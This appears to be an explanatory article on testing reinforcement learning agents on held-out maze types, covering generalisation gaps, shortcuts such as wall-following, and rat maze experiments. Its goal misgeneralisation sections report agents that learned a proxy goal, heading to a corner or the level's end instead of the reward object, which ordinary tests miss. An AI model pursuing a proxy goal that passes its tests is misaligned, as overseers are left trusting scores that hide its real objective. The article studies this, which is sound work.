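# Held-out maze tests for navigation skill in reinforcement learning agents

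## What is a held-out maze test, and how does it differ from an ordinary test set?

A held-out maze test measures whether an agent can find its way through types of maze that its designers left out of its training. The agent is a computer program that learns by reinforcement learning, which means it improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Researchers usually train the agent on many computer-generated mazes and then test it on other mazes from the same generator. A high score on this ordinary test set shows that the agent can solve the type of maze it practised on, but not that it can navigate more generally.

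### One episode in a maze

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory in which researchers give artificial agents tasks modelled on animal experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, in which the agent is a sphere one unit across in a fenced arena of 40 by 40 units. The experimenter places walls in the arena and a green sphere that stands for food. Each arrangement of walls, start position and goal is called a configuration, and a single attempt at it is an episode.

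At each time step, the agent observes a colour image from its camera and its own speed. It has no view from above, so a wall can hide the food. It then chooses one of nine actions, each combining a push forward, a push backward or no push with a right turn, a left turn or no turn. The simulator works out the resulting motion and returns a reward. Touching the food, a green sphere, ends the episode and earns a reward equal to the sphere's diameter. Each step incurs a penalty of 1/T, where T is the number of steps allowed.

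The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. With a sphere of diameter 2 and a limit of 500 steps, an agent that arrives after 250 steps collects 2 − 250/500 = 1.5. One that arrives after 50 steps collects 1.9, and one that never arrives finishes with −1. Because the return depends on both success and speed, researchers often also report the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the time limit. The later version of Animal-AI presented in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) also lets the experimenter set a pass mark, the return at which an episode counts as a success.

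The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current agents it is a neural network that gives each action a probability, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected return. A common training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and making actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20 per cent, in one round.

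### Three tests of the same agent

Suppose an agent trains on 2×2 room mazes, which have four rooms in a square and openings in the walls between them. A generator changes the positions of the openings, the start and the food for each configuration.

If an agent is scored on the same few dozen mazes it trained on, it can earn full marks by recognising each one and repeating a stored sequence of turns. Researchers nonetheless commonly scored agents this way for years. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) complained in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the most popular benchmarks still encouraged researchers to train and test on the same environments.

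Their remedy was to draw new test levels from the generator that produced the training levels. In the running example, these are 2×2 mazes the agent has not seen. The generator and its settings define the training distribution, so this is a same-distribution test. It detects a good deal of memorisation. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting in agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. They also built a maze task in which the agent sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it, and found a sizeable difference between training and test scores even after training on 20,000 mazes.

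In a held-out-type test, the experimenter puts the same agent into a circular maze, a type it has never encountered. A habit that works in every 2×2 maze, such as heading for the middle of a straight wall to look for an opening, may be useless there. Both this test and the same-distribution test are normally zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the test mazes. If its network has a memory, the agent may still remember what it saw earlier in the same episode.

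The same maze can belong to an ordinary test for one agent and a held-out test for another. A recent robotics experiment makes this easy to see. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, used PPO to train simulated wheeled robots that steer by a laser range scanner and know the direction and distance of the goal. Four generators supplied the maps. The sparse generator scatters obstacles over open ground, the maze generator builds corridors with dead ends, and the graph generator produces irregular passages that meet at odd angles. The fourth, wave function collapse (WFC), fits tiles together into warehouses, caverns, labyrinths and obstacle fields. Four specialist policies each trained on one generator and a fifth trained on all four. Jestel and colleagues then ran every policy on 1,000 maps from each generator, with these success rates:

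| Training maps | Sparse | Maze | Graph | WFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Graph | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| WFC | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

For each specialist, the column that matches its training is a same-distribution test, and the other three columns are tests on held-out types. The policy in the bottom row has no held-out types. The sparse specialist would look almost perfect if tested only on new sparse maps, but it failed on nearly every maze.

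However, the sparse specialist scored 3.3 per cent because it hit something in 96.7 per cent of its maze runs, and almost never because it ran out of time. A robot used to open ground may drive too fast for a corridor, or too directly at the goal, and crash before it has to find a route. A low score on a held-out type therefore shows that something failed to carry over, but not that it was navigation skill.

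### Contexts and the generalisation gap

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal account. It starts from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an environment, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The survey treats a whole collection of mazes as a single *contextual* Markov decision process, which adds a context c that picks out one maze, much as a seed or a list of settings would. The context can change only between episodes.

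In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023), an agent moves through a small grid world of four rooms. The context consists of the doorway positions, the agent's starting cell, the direction it faces and the goal location. In the running example, the context would also include the maze type.

To design an experiment is then to choose two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. The agent may learn only from the first, and its task is to earn the highest possible return on the second. Write R(π, C) for the average return of policy π over contexts drawn from the set C. The generalisation gap is

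GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

If an agent scores an average of 1.8 on its training mazes and 1.2 on the test mazes, its gap is 0.6. If two agents have the same training score, the one with the smaller gap generalises better.

The gap between training and held-out scores can be misleading when the agents being compared have different training scores. Suppose an agent acts at random and finds the food in a fifth of the 2×2 training mazes. It has learned nothing from those mazes, so new ones from the same generator are just as hard for it, and it finds the food in about a fifth of them too. Its gap is about zero, the same as a perfect agent's.

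This happens in practice. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the return of random play on eight games from ProcGen, a widely used suite with computer-generated levels. In the game heist, trained agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, while random play earned 3.15, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Longer training raised the agents' return on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not change their return on new levels. The gap widened because the agents had learned something about the training levels. Ranking the agents by gap alone would have favored the ones with less training, though neither group did better than random play on new levels.

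Another difficulty with held-out types is that one type of maze may be easier than another. The agent that Jestel and colleagues trained on mazes succeeded on 75.1 per cent of mazes and 84.6 per cent of sparse maps, so its gap between the two is negative, at −9.5 percentage points. It was still less successful on sparse maps than the policy trained on them, which reached 99.5 per cent. A held-out score is much easier to interpret alongside the chance baseline, which is the score of an agent that acts at random in the same test, and the score of an agent trained on the held-out type. Kirk and colleagues recommend that researchers judge agents mainly on test performance and use the gap as a supplement.

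### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

A test can differ from training by a little or a lot, and researchers have named the main degrees of difference. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied physical parameters of six control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They called it interpolation when the test parameters resembled those in training and extrapolation when they did not, and they found extrapolation harder.

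Kirk and colleagues add a case between interpolation and extrapolation, which they call combinatorial interpolation. For example, a maze generator might have two settings, the number of rooms along each side and the width of the openings. The training mazes have either two to four rooms per side with openings six units wide, or two rooms per side with openings two to six units wide. A new 2×2 maze with openings four units wide requires interpolation. A 4×4 maze with openings two units wide requires combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has met both values in training but never together. A 6×6 maze requires extrapolation, because it is outside the training range.

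Maze type does not fit on such a scale, since adding rooms to a square maze never makes it circular. For unordered factors like this, Kirk and colleagues count only the values that appeared in training as inside the training range. An agent trained only on 2×2 mazes is therefore extrapolating in any circular maze, and a held-out-type test measures extrapolation along an unordered factor. They rank this as the hardest form of extrapolation, above the ordered kind, and see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning methods to succeed at it without prior knowledge, helpful built-in assumptions or some way of adapting during the test.

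The robot results only partly fit that expectation. The WFC specialist succeeded on 93.5 per cent of graph maps and 98.7 per cent of sparse ones, although it had trained on neither. Its training maps mixed open areas with narrow corridors, so they probably shared many features with the graph and sparse maps. Experimenters define the types, and two types can share most of what matters to the agent. The classification even depends on how the experimenter describes the mazes. If the description lists wall positions and angles instead of giving a type label, square and circular mazes become points in one large space, and the experimenter can measure the distance between them.

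A held-out-type test also requires a generator that lets the experimenter exclude a type of maze. Many environments don't allow this because they accept only a random seed. Kirk and colleagues argue that training an agent on nearly all the seeds and testing it on the few left out establishes little beyond the absence of memorisation. When experimenters can control the settings, they can test both near to and far from the training conditions in one study. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, using simulated bodies that varied in properties such as mass and limb length. They sampled 20 contexts for training, 20 for an interpolation test and 20 for an extrapolation test, with no overlap between the sets.

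### The Animal-AI proposal

In 2019 Beyret and colleagues proposed that an agent meant to learn to navigate should train on configurations that contain none of the maze types in its test. They illustrated the idea with two PPO agents and four types of maze. They took the rule from research on animal cognition, where scientists usually want to see how an animal behaves the first time it encounters a type of maze and regard practice on similar mazes as a confound, because that practice could explain a good score.

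The proposal provisionally defines transferable navigation skill as the ability to reach goals in maze types on which the agent did not train. The definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent could meet it by remembering where it has been, following walls or using some other method. The skill is a matter of degree and is relative to the training set. The WFC specialist reached the goal in 58.9 per cent of the corridor mazes, which would count as a fair amount of the skill if one of the four kinds of layout in its training had not been a labyrinth.

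## What can a test on new mazes from the training generator miss?

A test on new mazes from the training generator exposes memorised routes and estimates the agent's success rate across the generator's whole distribution of mazes. The estimate is unbiased if the test mazes are drawn independently, and its margin of error depends on the number of mazes.

An agent that is memorising its training levels can seem to be learning the game. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced ProcGen, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began at the first level, moved on when the agent finished a level and ended when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost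 nothing about the game in general.

A test on new mazes from the training generator estimates performance only on mazes from that generator. An agent may rely on any feature those mazes share, and testing it on more of them will not reveal this. Researchers call a rule based on such a feature a shortcut if it earns reward on the training distribution without the skill the test is meant to measure.

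### A wall-follower with a perfect score

Suppose a generator makes mazes without loops. A common method, Kruskal's algorithm, starts from a grid of closed cells and checks the walls between them in random order. It removes a wall only if no route yet connects the cells on either side. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells, and every piece of wall connects to the outer wall.

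An agent can solve all of these mazes without planning or remembering where it has been, by keeping its right hand on the wall. In each cell it turns right if it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns left, and turns back at a dead end. Because the walls form a single piece, this takes the agent down every passage and back. A maze of 10 by 10 cells has 99 openings between its 100 cells, and the agent goes through each opening at most twice, so it reaches the food within 198 moves.

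Now test this agent on 1,000 fresh loop-free mazes, with enough time for 198 moves. It solves them all. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of 1,000 successes in a row would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3 per cent.

The next test puts the agent in a different type of maze, a square of 5 by 5 cells. A wall around the central 3 by 3 cells forms a room with one opening, in the middle of one side. The food is in a corner of the room, hidden behind the wall. A corridor of 16 cells surrounds the room, so the room's wall does not touch the outer wall.

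The agent starts in the corridor with its right hand on the outer wall and walks anticlockwise. The opening to the room is on its left, but the rule allows a left turn only when the ways to the right and straight ahead are both blocked. So the agent walks past the opening, turns left at each corner and returns to its starting point after 16 moves. It keeps circling until time runs out, as it will every time it starts this way.

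The wall-following rule fails when the food is beside a wall that is detached from the one the agent is following. A loop alone does not make it fail. The agent would still find food anywhere in the corridor, and if it started in the opposite direction, with its right hand on the room's wall, it would follow that wall into the room and find the food there.

If the training generator makes only loop-free mazes, testing on more of them cannot reveal that an agent that follows walls may fail in mazes with detached walls. With 10,000 test mazes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate falls to 0.03 per cent, but this bound applies only to loop-free mazes. Scoring speed as well as success would help a little, because a wall-follower explores many dead ends and scores lower than an agent that takes the shortest route. The lower score would show that the agent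 is slow, but not that it may fail when walls are detached.

This example is close to real benchmarks. The maze game in ProcGen uses Kruskal's algorithm, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that its mazes have no loops or islands of wall. A wall-follower would solve all of them, given enough time. Another ProcGen game, Chaser, does have loops, because its generator removes walls from a Kruskal maze until no dead ends remain. Under the usual protocol, though, researchers train and test a separate agent on each game, so an agent trained on the maze game never encounters loops.

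### Early tests on unseen mazes

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) investigated whether an agent learns a maze's layout as it explores and then uses that knowledge. They generated 1,100 random maps in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game environment. They trained agents on increasingly large subsets of 1,000 of the maps and tested them on the other 100. They used a network with memory and trained it with A3C, a predecessor of PPO.

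Each episode lasted 1,200 steps. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted elsewhere in the same maze, while the goal stayed in place. An agent that had learned the layout should find the goal faster the second time. Dhiman and colleagues divided the time the agent took to first reach the goal by its average time to reach it again. An agent that needs 300 steps at first and an average of 100 afterwards scores 3, while one that gains nothing from experience scores about 1.

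The average reward on unseen maps rose when the number of training maps increased from 10 to 100, then stayed level at 500 and 1,000. But the time ratio showed no measurable use of the layout on those maps, so reward alone could lead an observer to conclude wrongly that 100 training maps were enough to learn to navigate. The researchers suggested that the agents had learned an average way of exploring, for which 100 maps already offered enough variety.

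The ratio was also close to 1 when the researchers tested agents on ten of the 1,000 maps used to train them. By this measure, the agents were no better on familiar maps than on new ones, so comparing training and test scores could not have revealed the weakness. Agents trained on a single map with a moving goal did find the goal faster after the first time, though not by the shortest route.

Dhiman and colleagues then tried two very simple maps, each with two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4 per cent of the time on one and 42.6 per cent on the other, no better than chance. On the first, they set off in whatever direction they were facing. The method used to generate the training maps normally makes mazes without loops, so a choice between two routes was probably new to the agents. The two maps were therefore an informal test on a held-out type of maze, but the main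 finding did not depend on them. The 100 unseen maps from the training generator were enough to reveal the problem once the researchers measured more than reward.

ProcGen turned the same-distribution test into a standard protocol the following year. It has 16 games, and a seed number determines each level. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting, or 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting, and then testing on the full distribution. In the maze game, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes that range from 3×3 to 25×25. The agent sees an image of the whole maze, so it needs less memory than an agent with a first-person view.

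They also trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents trained on small sets overfit strongly in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later described training on the first 200 levels and testing on the full distribution as common practice.

Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with masked observations and used its score, rather than a chance baseline, as the bottom of the scale. They set this at 5 points out of 10 for easy mazes and 4 for hard ones. The only reward is 10 points for the cheese, so an agent that cannot see the maze finds it in about half of the easy mazes. A score of 6 on easy mazes is therefore only slightly better than the score of an agent that cannot see.

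Kirk and colleagues also object that relying entirely on random generation limits the precision of research. In ProcGen, a single seed determines the maze's size and layout, the position of the cheese and the background, so when an agent fails on some seeds, the experimenter cannot easily tell which of these caused the failure. They recommend combining random generation with factors the experimenter can control.

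### Cheese in the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) modified the ProcGen maze game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 of these mazes for 200 million steps, then tested it in mazes with the cheese in a random place. The same algorithm generated the walls in both sets of mazes, and only the rule for placing the cheese changed.

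A test on new mazes from the training generator can miss that an agent has learned the wrong goal. One agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still found its way through unfamiliar corridors, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" had produced the same behaviour and reward. More mazes from that generator would also have had the cheese in the corner, so testing on them could not have shown which goal the agent had learned.

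Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. The success rate alone does not distinguish the two, since an agent that wanders at random and one that walks straight to the wrong corner both miss the cheese.

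One way to distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one repeating a memorised route is to calculate how probable its path is under two hypotheses. Under the first, the agent is pursuing some goal. Under the second, it is following a fixed set of reactions to what is directly in front of it. This method was tested on example paths constructed on a 20×20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the wrong cell, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal. For paths that imitated a memorised route, with random moves whenever the agent was off it, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. For most maze studies, it is simpler to record where the agent ends up when it misses the goal.

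Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a square region in the upper right corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent whose training region was 5×5 on 10,000 mazes with the cheese anywhere. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. That figure alone would understate how well it navigated, because it often headed for the corner when it missed the cheese, although in some mazes it reached neither. Mini and colleagues could predict whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point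 where the routes diverged. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, because the training goal was both.

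A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports preference and capability separately. It uses 5×5 mazes without dead ends, which are so small that even an agent moving at random usually reaches an object within the 500-step limit. Speed therefore measures skill much better than success rate does. A trained agent takes 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random one.

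The platform game CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Cobbe and colleagues designed it so that the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. Testing on new levels with this layout can show whether an agent has learned to avoid obstacles, but not whether it is looking for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, their agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

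Even then, the agent's goal was unclear, because every level also ended at a wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. This fits a goal of moving right better than a goal of reaching the wall. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

### When exceptions are rare

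Real training sets usually contain a few exceptions, such as a maze with the cheese in the middle. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent with the wrong goal can still come close to the best possible training score if these exceptions are rare enough.

Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner is not the best way to get the cheese. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of these mazes and does as well as the best possible agent in all others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it stops at one whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training could produce the corner-seeking agent.

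Suppose exceptions make up a share β of the mazes the agent meets in use, and going to the corner reduces its return by more than C in each of them. The agent then loses more than βC on average, which can be most of the return if β is close to 1.

Exceptions are as rare in a same-distribution test as in training. Suppose that one maze in 1,000 has the cheese outside the usual corner. A test of 1,000 mazes then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such maze, and if it contains any, it will usually have only one or two. The corner-seeking agent would succeed in about 99.9 per cent of the test mazes, and an experimenter would probably dismiss an occasional failure as noise. An agent that sought the cheese but got lost once in 1,000 mazes would have the same score.

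The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, not that training will produce one. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found goal misgeneralisation in grid-world experiments when they trained agents on mazes drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It was less common with methods that adapt the training mazes to an agent's weaknesses.

### Current practice, and when it is enough

Tests on new mazes from the training generator are still common. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests agents that plan routes using a learned model that predicts the results of their actions. The mazes are random layouts of walls and open cells on a small grid, 25 for training and 20 for testing. On the longest routes, planning at two time scales succeeded in 83 per cent of trials, compared with 44 per cent at a single scale.

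The paper calls the difference between the two sets of layouts "geometric distribution shift", but one generator made both sets, so they come from the same distribution. The test is still informative because an agent could easily overfit to 25 layouts. It would probably also detect an agent that only follows walls, since 50 to 80 per cent of the cells are open and the most open layouts must contain loops. The test's main limitation is its small number of layouts. An agent that succeeded on all 20 could still, at the 95 per cent confidence level, fail on up to 14 per cent of the layouts that the generator can produce.

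In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a small language model on 7,424 mazes and test it on 400, all on a 17×17 grid. The model receives each maze as a string of symbols and outputs a path. The paper studies how best to divide a fixed number of practice attempts among easy and hard problems. A same-distribution test is reasonable for that purpose, because the paper compares training methods and the comparison does not depend on the agent handling other types of maze.

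A broader defence of the same-distribution test is that it measures what matters whenever the agent will be used on mazes like those it trained on. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a report on a ProcGen competition, contrasts robustness to a change of domain with "true generalization across a task distribution". On this view, generalisation means performance on unseen mazes from the training distribution, and coping with a different type of maze is a separate problem.

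The defence is sound if its premise holds. If every maze an agent will ever meet is loop-free, wall-following is an easy and reliable solution, and its failure in a maze with a detached wall does not matter. A test on a held-out maze type could even lead a designer to reject the best agent for the job. Kirk and colleagues similarly warn that improving generalisation in some settings could make it worse in others. The same-distribution test also has a statistical advantage, because its mazes are a random sample of those the agent will meet. The 0.3 per cent bound therefore applies directly to the agent in use, but no such bound carries over from one maze type to another.

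But the match has to include everything the agent might rely on. In the cheese experiment, the same algorithm generated the walls in training and testing, and changing where the cheese was placed was enough to make the agent fail. A game designer can guarantee that future levels will follow the same rules, because the generator will produce them. Someone building a delivery robot can't control the buildings it will enter, and would have to check whether the training maps share regularities that real buildings lack.

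## How do animal researchers test navigation in a maze the animal has not met?

Animal researchers test navigation by changing a maze, or by putting the animal in a new one, and scoring what it does before it has had time to learn the correct route. A rat that runs a familiar maze without a mistake may know where the food is, or it may have learned a sequence of movements that ends there. Its behavior looks the same in both cases until something in the maze changes.

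### What a first-presentation test requires

A first-presentation test scores an animal on its first encounter with an apparatus. A good score is evidence of a skill only under three conditions. Beyret and colleagues listed them in their Animal-AI proposal, and *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) explains them more fully.

To do the task, the animal must already be able to move about and recognise the parts of the apparatus, and it must want the food. A frightened rat may sit still in a maze it could easily solve, so experimenters often spend days getting their animals used to handling and to eating in the food box.

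The task must also require the skill under study. If the food is in plain view with nothing in the way, an animal can reach it without remembering or working anything out.

Finally, the experimenter has to remove other ways of succeeding. Rats can learn to use smells left by earlier rats, including rats that found no food, and many older experiments did not account for this. A rat can also succeed by repeating a trained sequence of turns that happens to lead to the food.

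Practice on similar mazes is a confound. If a rat has practised in ten mazes that all had food at the end of a left-hand alley, and it turns left in the eleventh and finds food, it may have worked out the route or repeated a habit. The experimenter cannot tell which from its score, but can rule out the habit by testing a rat that has never been in such a maze.

A maze also quickly stops being new to the animal. Watson (1907), in *Kinesthetic and Organic Sensations*, timed white rats in a version of the Hampton Court hedge maze with a correct path 40 feet long. Their first trip took 16.2 minutes on average, the second 7.2 minutes and the tenth about one minute. By then the time mostly reflects what the rat remembers of that particular maze. Watson criticised an earlier experimenter, Willard Small, for letting rats loose in the maze for a whole night before timing them. Nobody had watched the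 rats overnight, so Small's records could not show how rats deal with a maze they have never met.

### Rats that ran into the wall

To find out which senses rats use in a maze, Watson operated on rats to remove their sight, sense of smell or part of their hearing. They still learned the maze at about the normal speed. He concluded that a rat runs mainly by the feel of its own movements, which psychologists call kinaesthesis, but the experiments only showed which senses a rat could do without.

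In 1908 Watson and Harvey Carr tested the idea directly with a maze whose alleys they could lengthen or shorten without changing the order of the turns. One group of rats learned the long version and another the short one, and each group then ran the other version. The rats used to long alleys gathered speed as usual and ran with full force into the wall at the end of a shortened one. The rats used to short alleys tried to turn into solid wall where the openings had been.

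A rat that was looking for the openings would have done neither. The altered maze therefore ruled out the explanation that the rats' runs were nearly perfect because they could see where they were going. The test worked only briefly, because the rats soon learned the new distance after a failure. An experimenter who averaged 30 runs in the altered maze might have concluded that the change hardly mattered.

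A chain of movements does not explain everything the rats did. When experimenters rotated the Hampton Court maze by 180 degrees, every turn stayed the same, but the rats' performance broke down, even if they were blind. Watson had no clear explanation for this. Carr (1917), in *Maze Studies with the White Rat*, also argued that rats can use sight and smell even when they ignore them, and Stella Vincent had shown that they use both if the maze is suitably arranged. The 1908 result therefore applies to rats in a walled maze with little to look at, and a habit formed there may not show the best a rat can do.

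### A blocked path and twelve new ones

Carr and Watson had shown how a habit fails when the maze changes. The psychologist Edward Tolman looked for behaviour that a habit could not produce. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) proposed that a rat expects food at a place if, when the trained path is blocked and several others are open, it takes the one that points straight there. This definition was stricter than saying that the hungry rat will run down the path it was trained on, which describes only a habit. Runs on the trained path could not distinguish the two definitions, so the experiment needed a configuration that the rats had never seen.

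The experimenters trained 56 female rats to cross a round table three feet wide, enter a walled alley on the far side, and follow a narrow raised path that turned left, then right twice, to a food box. The rats learned the last stretch first. By the end of the fourth day, each had run the whole route only five times.

On the fifth day the experimenters blocked the alley and removed the rest of the route. They replaced it with 12 straight paths, each six feet long, that radiated from the table at 10-degree intervals. Six shorter paths filled the space to the left, where the room was too small for long ones. Each rat had one trial, which ended when it ran to the end of a path. The experimenters turned the table top after every rat so that the next rat could not follow its tracks.

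The experimenters excluded three rats that made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53 rats, 19 (36 per cent) chose path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen among the 12 long paths at random, four or five would have taken path 6 on average, and the probability of 19 or more doing so would have been less than one in a million. Only 9 per cent took either of the two paths closest to the original alley.

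So the result was not luck, and the 19 rats were not repeating the trained sequence of turns, which no longer led anywhere. But most rats did not take the shortcut. Tolman and colleagues thought these rats had not yet learned where the food was and would have chosen correctly after a few more days of training. Every rat, including the successful ones, walked around the edge of the table, tried more than one path and took at least 85 seconds to choose.

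### The lamp behind the food

The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp six inches behind the food box, and it stayed there during the test. The rats had run towards it at the end of every training trial, so perhaps they were running towards it again. In terms of the three conditions, the experimenters had not removed this other way of succeeding.

Tolman and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They replied that a rat cannot judge where it is without landmarks, and that the lamp served as one. They also noted that a rat faced the lamp head-on during the last stretch of the trained route, but on path 6 the light reached it at 50 degrees. If that was similar enough to trigger the old response, they argued, many rats should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats chose either path.

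The argument has some force against the idea that the rat responds to any light roughly like the one it remembers. It is weaker against the idea that the rat heads for the lamp by the straightest path it can find, because the lamp and the food had been in nearly the same place and a path to one led more or less to the other. An experimenter would have to move the lamp away from the food to tell whether the rat was heading for the lamp or for the food's location.

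Later experiments did not support the prediction about training. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan (1947) gave rats up to nine periods of training and still found no significant tendency to choose the shortcut. Thirty per cent of the rats took paths next to the blocked one, as they might from habit.

The turns in the training route were another possible cause. The original route had two right turns and one left, ending with a right, and path 6 was also to the right of the alley. Other experimenters found that rats tended to take paths on the right, in the general direction of the food. This tendency disappeared when the experimenters gave the training route equal numbers of left and right turns and made the last one a left. A habit of turning right might explain why rats in the original experiment favoured the right side of the table, but not why so many picked path 6 and so few picked its neighbours.

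In *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, Kim reviews this history and points out that few psychologists know about the failed replications. Kim thinks a behaviourist account, in which animals learn responses to particular stimuli, may explain the original result better than a mental map of the maze does.

Experiments with people have added to the doubts. The entry *Studies in spatial learning. I. Orientation and the short-cut* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a failed attempt by Wilson and Wilson in 2018. Their participants followed the original procedure with no distinctive cues near the goal, and did not choose the corridor that led most directly to it. In *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*, participants explored a virtual copy of Tolman's maze that included the light. They tended either to follow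 the route they had learned or to use the light as a beacon. People did the same when the experimenters added distant landmarks, and when they received better information about their own movements.

People can take shortcuts, so these failures reflect the apparatus more than human ability. They also make the light a serious alternative explanation for the rats' choices. The 1946 experiment still rules out a fixed sequence of turns as the explanation for the 19 rats on path 6, but nobody has shown that those rats would have gone to the food's old location if the lamp had been somewhere else.

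### Six practice problems and twelve new ones

One test trial per rat answers a single question cleanly, but it is a small sample of behaviour. In 1946, Donald Hebb and Kenneth Williams introduced a maze in which a rat can face a long series of different problems. It is a square box with barriers that the experimenter can rearrange within minutes.

Rabinovitch (1949), in *Standardization of a Closed Field Intelligence Test for Rats*, standardized a maze test for rats. The floor has 36 squares, and the entrance and the food box are always at opposite corners. The rats first practise on six training layouts, and the experimenter changes the layout each time. They continue until they have twice made nine runs to the food within a total of 60 seconds, which usually takes seven to ten days. The practice teaches them where the food is and makes them calm enough to go there "in spite of changes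 in the position of barriers".

The rats then run 12 new layouts, two a day, eight times each. The score is the number of times they enter a wrong turning. Counting successes would be useless because the entrance and the food box are both on the outer wall, so a rat that followed the wall would always reach the food eventually.

Rabinovitch tested three groups of rats. Nine raised in a large, varied enclosure made an average of 88.0 errors over the 12 problems, and nine raised in ordinary cages made 102.2. Ten cage-reared rats with damage to the cortex made 159.5. The difference between the cage-reared rats with and without cortical damage was significant at the 1 per cent level, but the difference between the two undamaged groups reached only the 10 per cent level. The rats took a mirror-image version of the test a few days later, and their rankings on the two versions correlated at 0.84.

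Because the test layouts differ from the practice ones, a rat cannot do well by repeating a sequence of turns from practice. A low error score is therefore better evidence of a general ability than fast running in one familiar maze. But the box, the entrance and the location of the food never change, and the practice layouts use the same kinds of barrier as the test, so the design is closer to a same-distribution test than to a held-out-type test. The error score also combines the first run in each layout with seven later ones, so it measures both how a rat copes with a new layout and how fast it learns one. To measure only how a rat copes with a new layout, an experimenter would have to score the first run separately.

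The rats may also have been learning during the test. In a preliminary study, Rabinovitch gave 24 problems to 30 rats in six different orders. A problem's position in the series affected its difficulty more than anything else did, while the layout just before it made no significant difference. The rats were most likely getting better at this kind of problem in general, which would concern a researcher who regards practice as a confound.

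### Food behind a barrier

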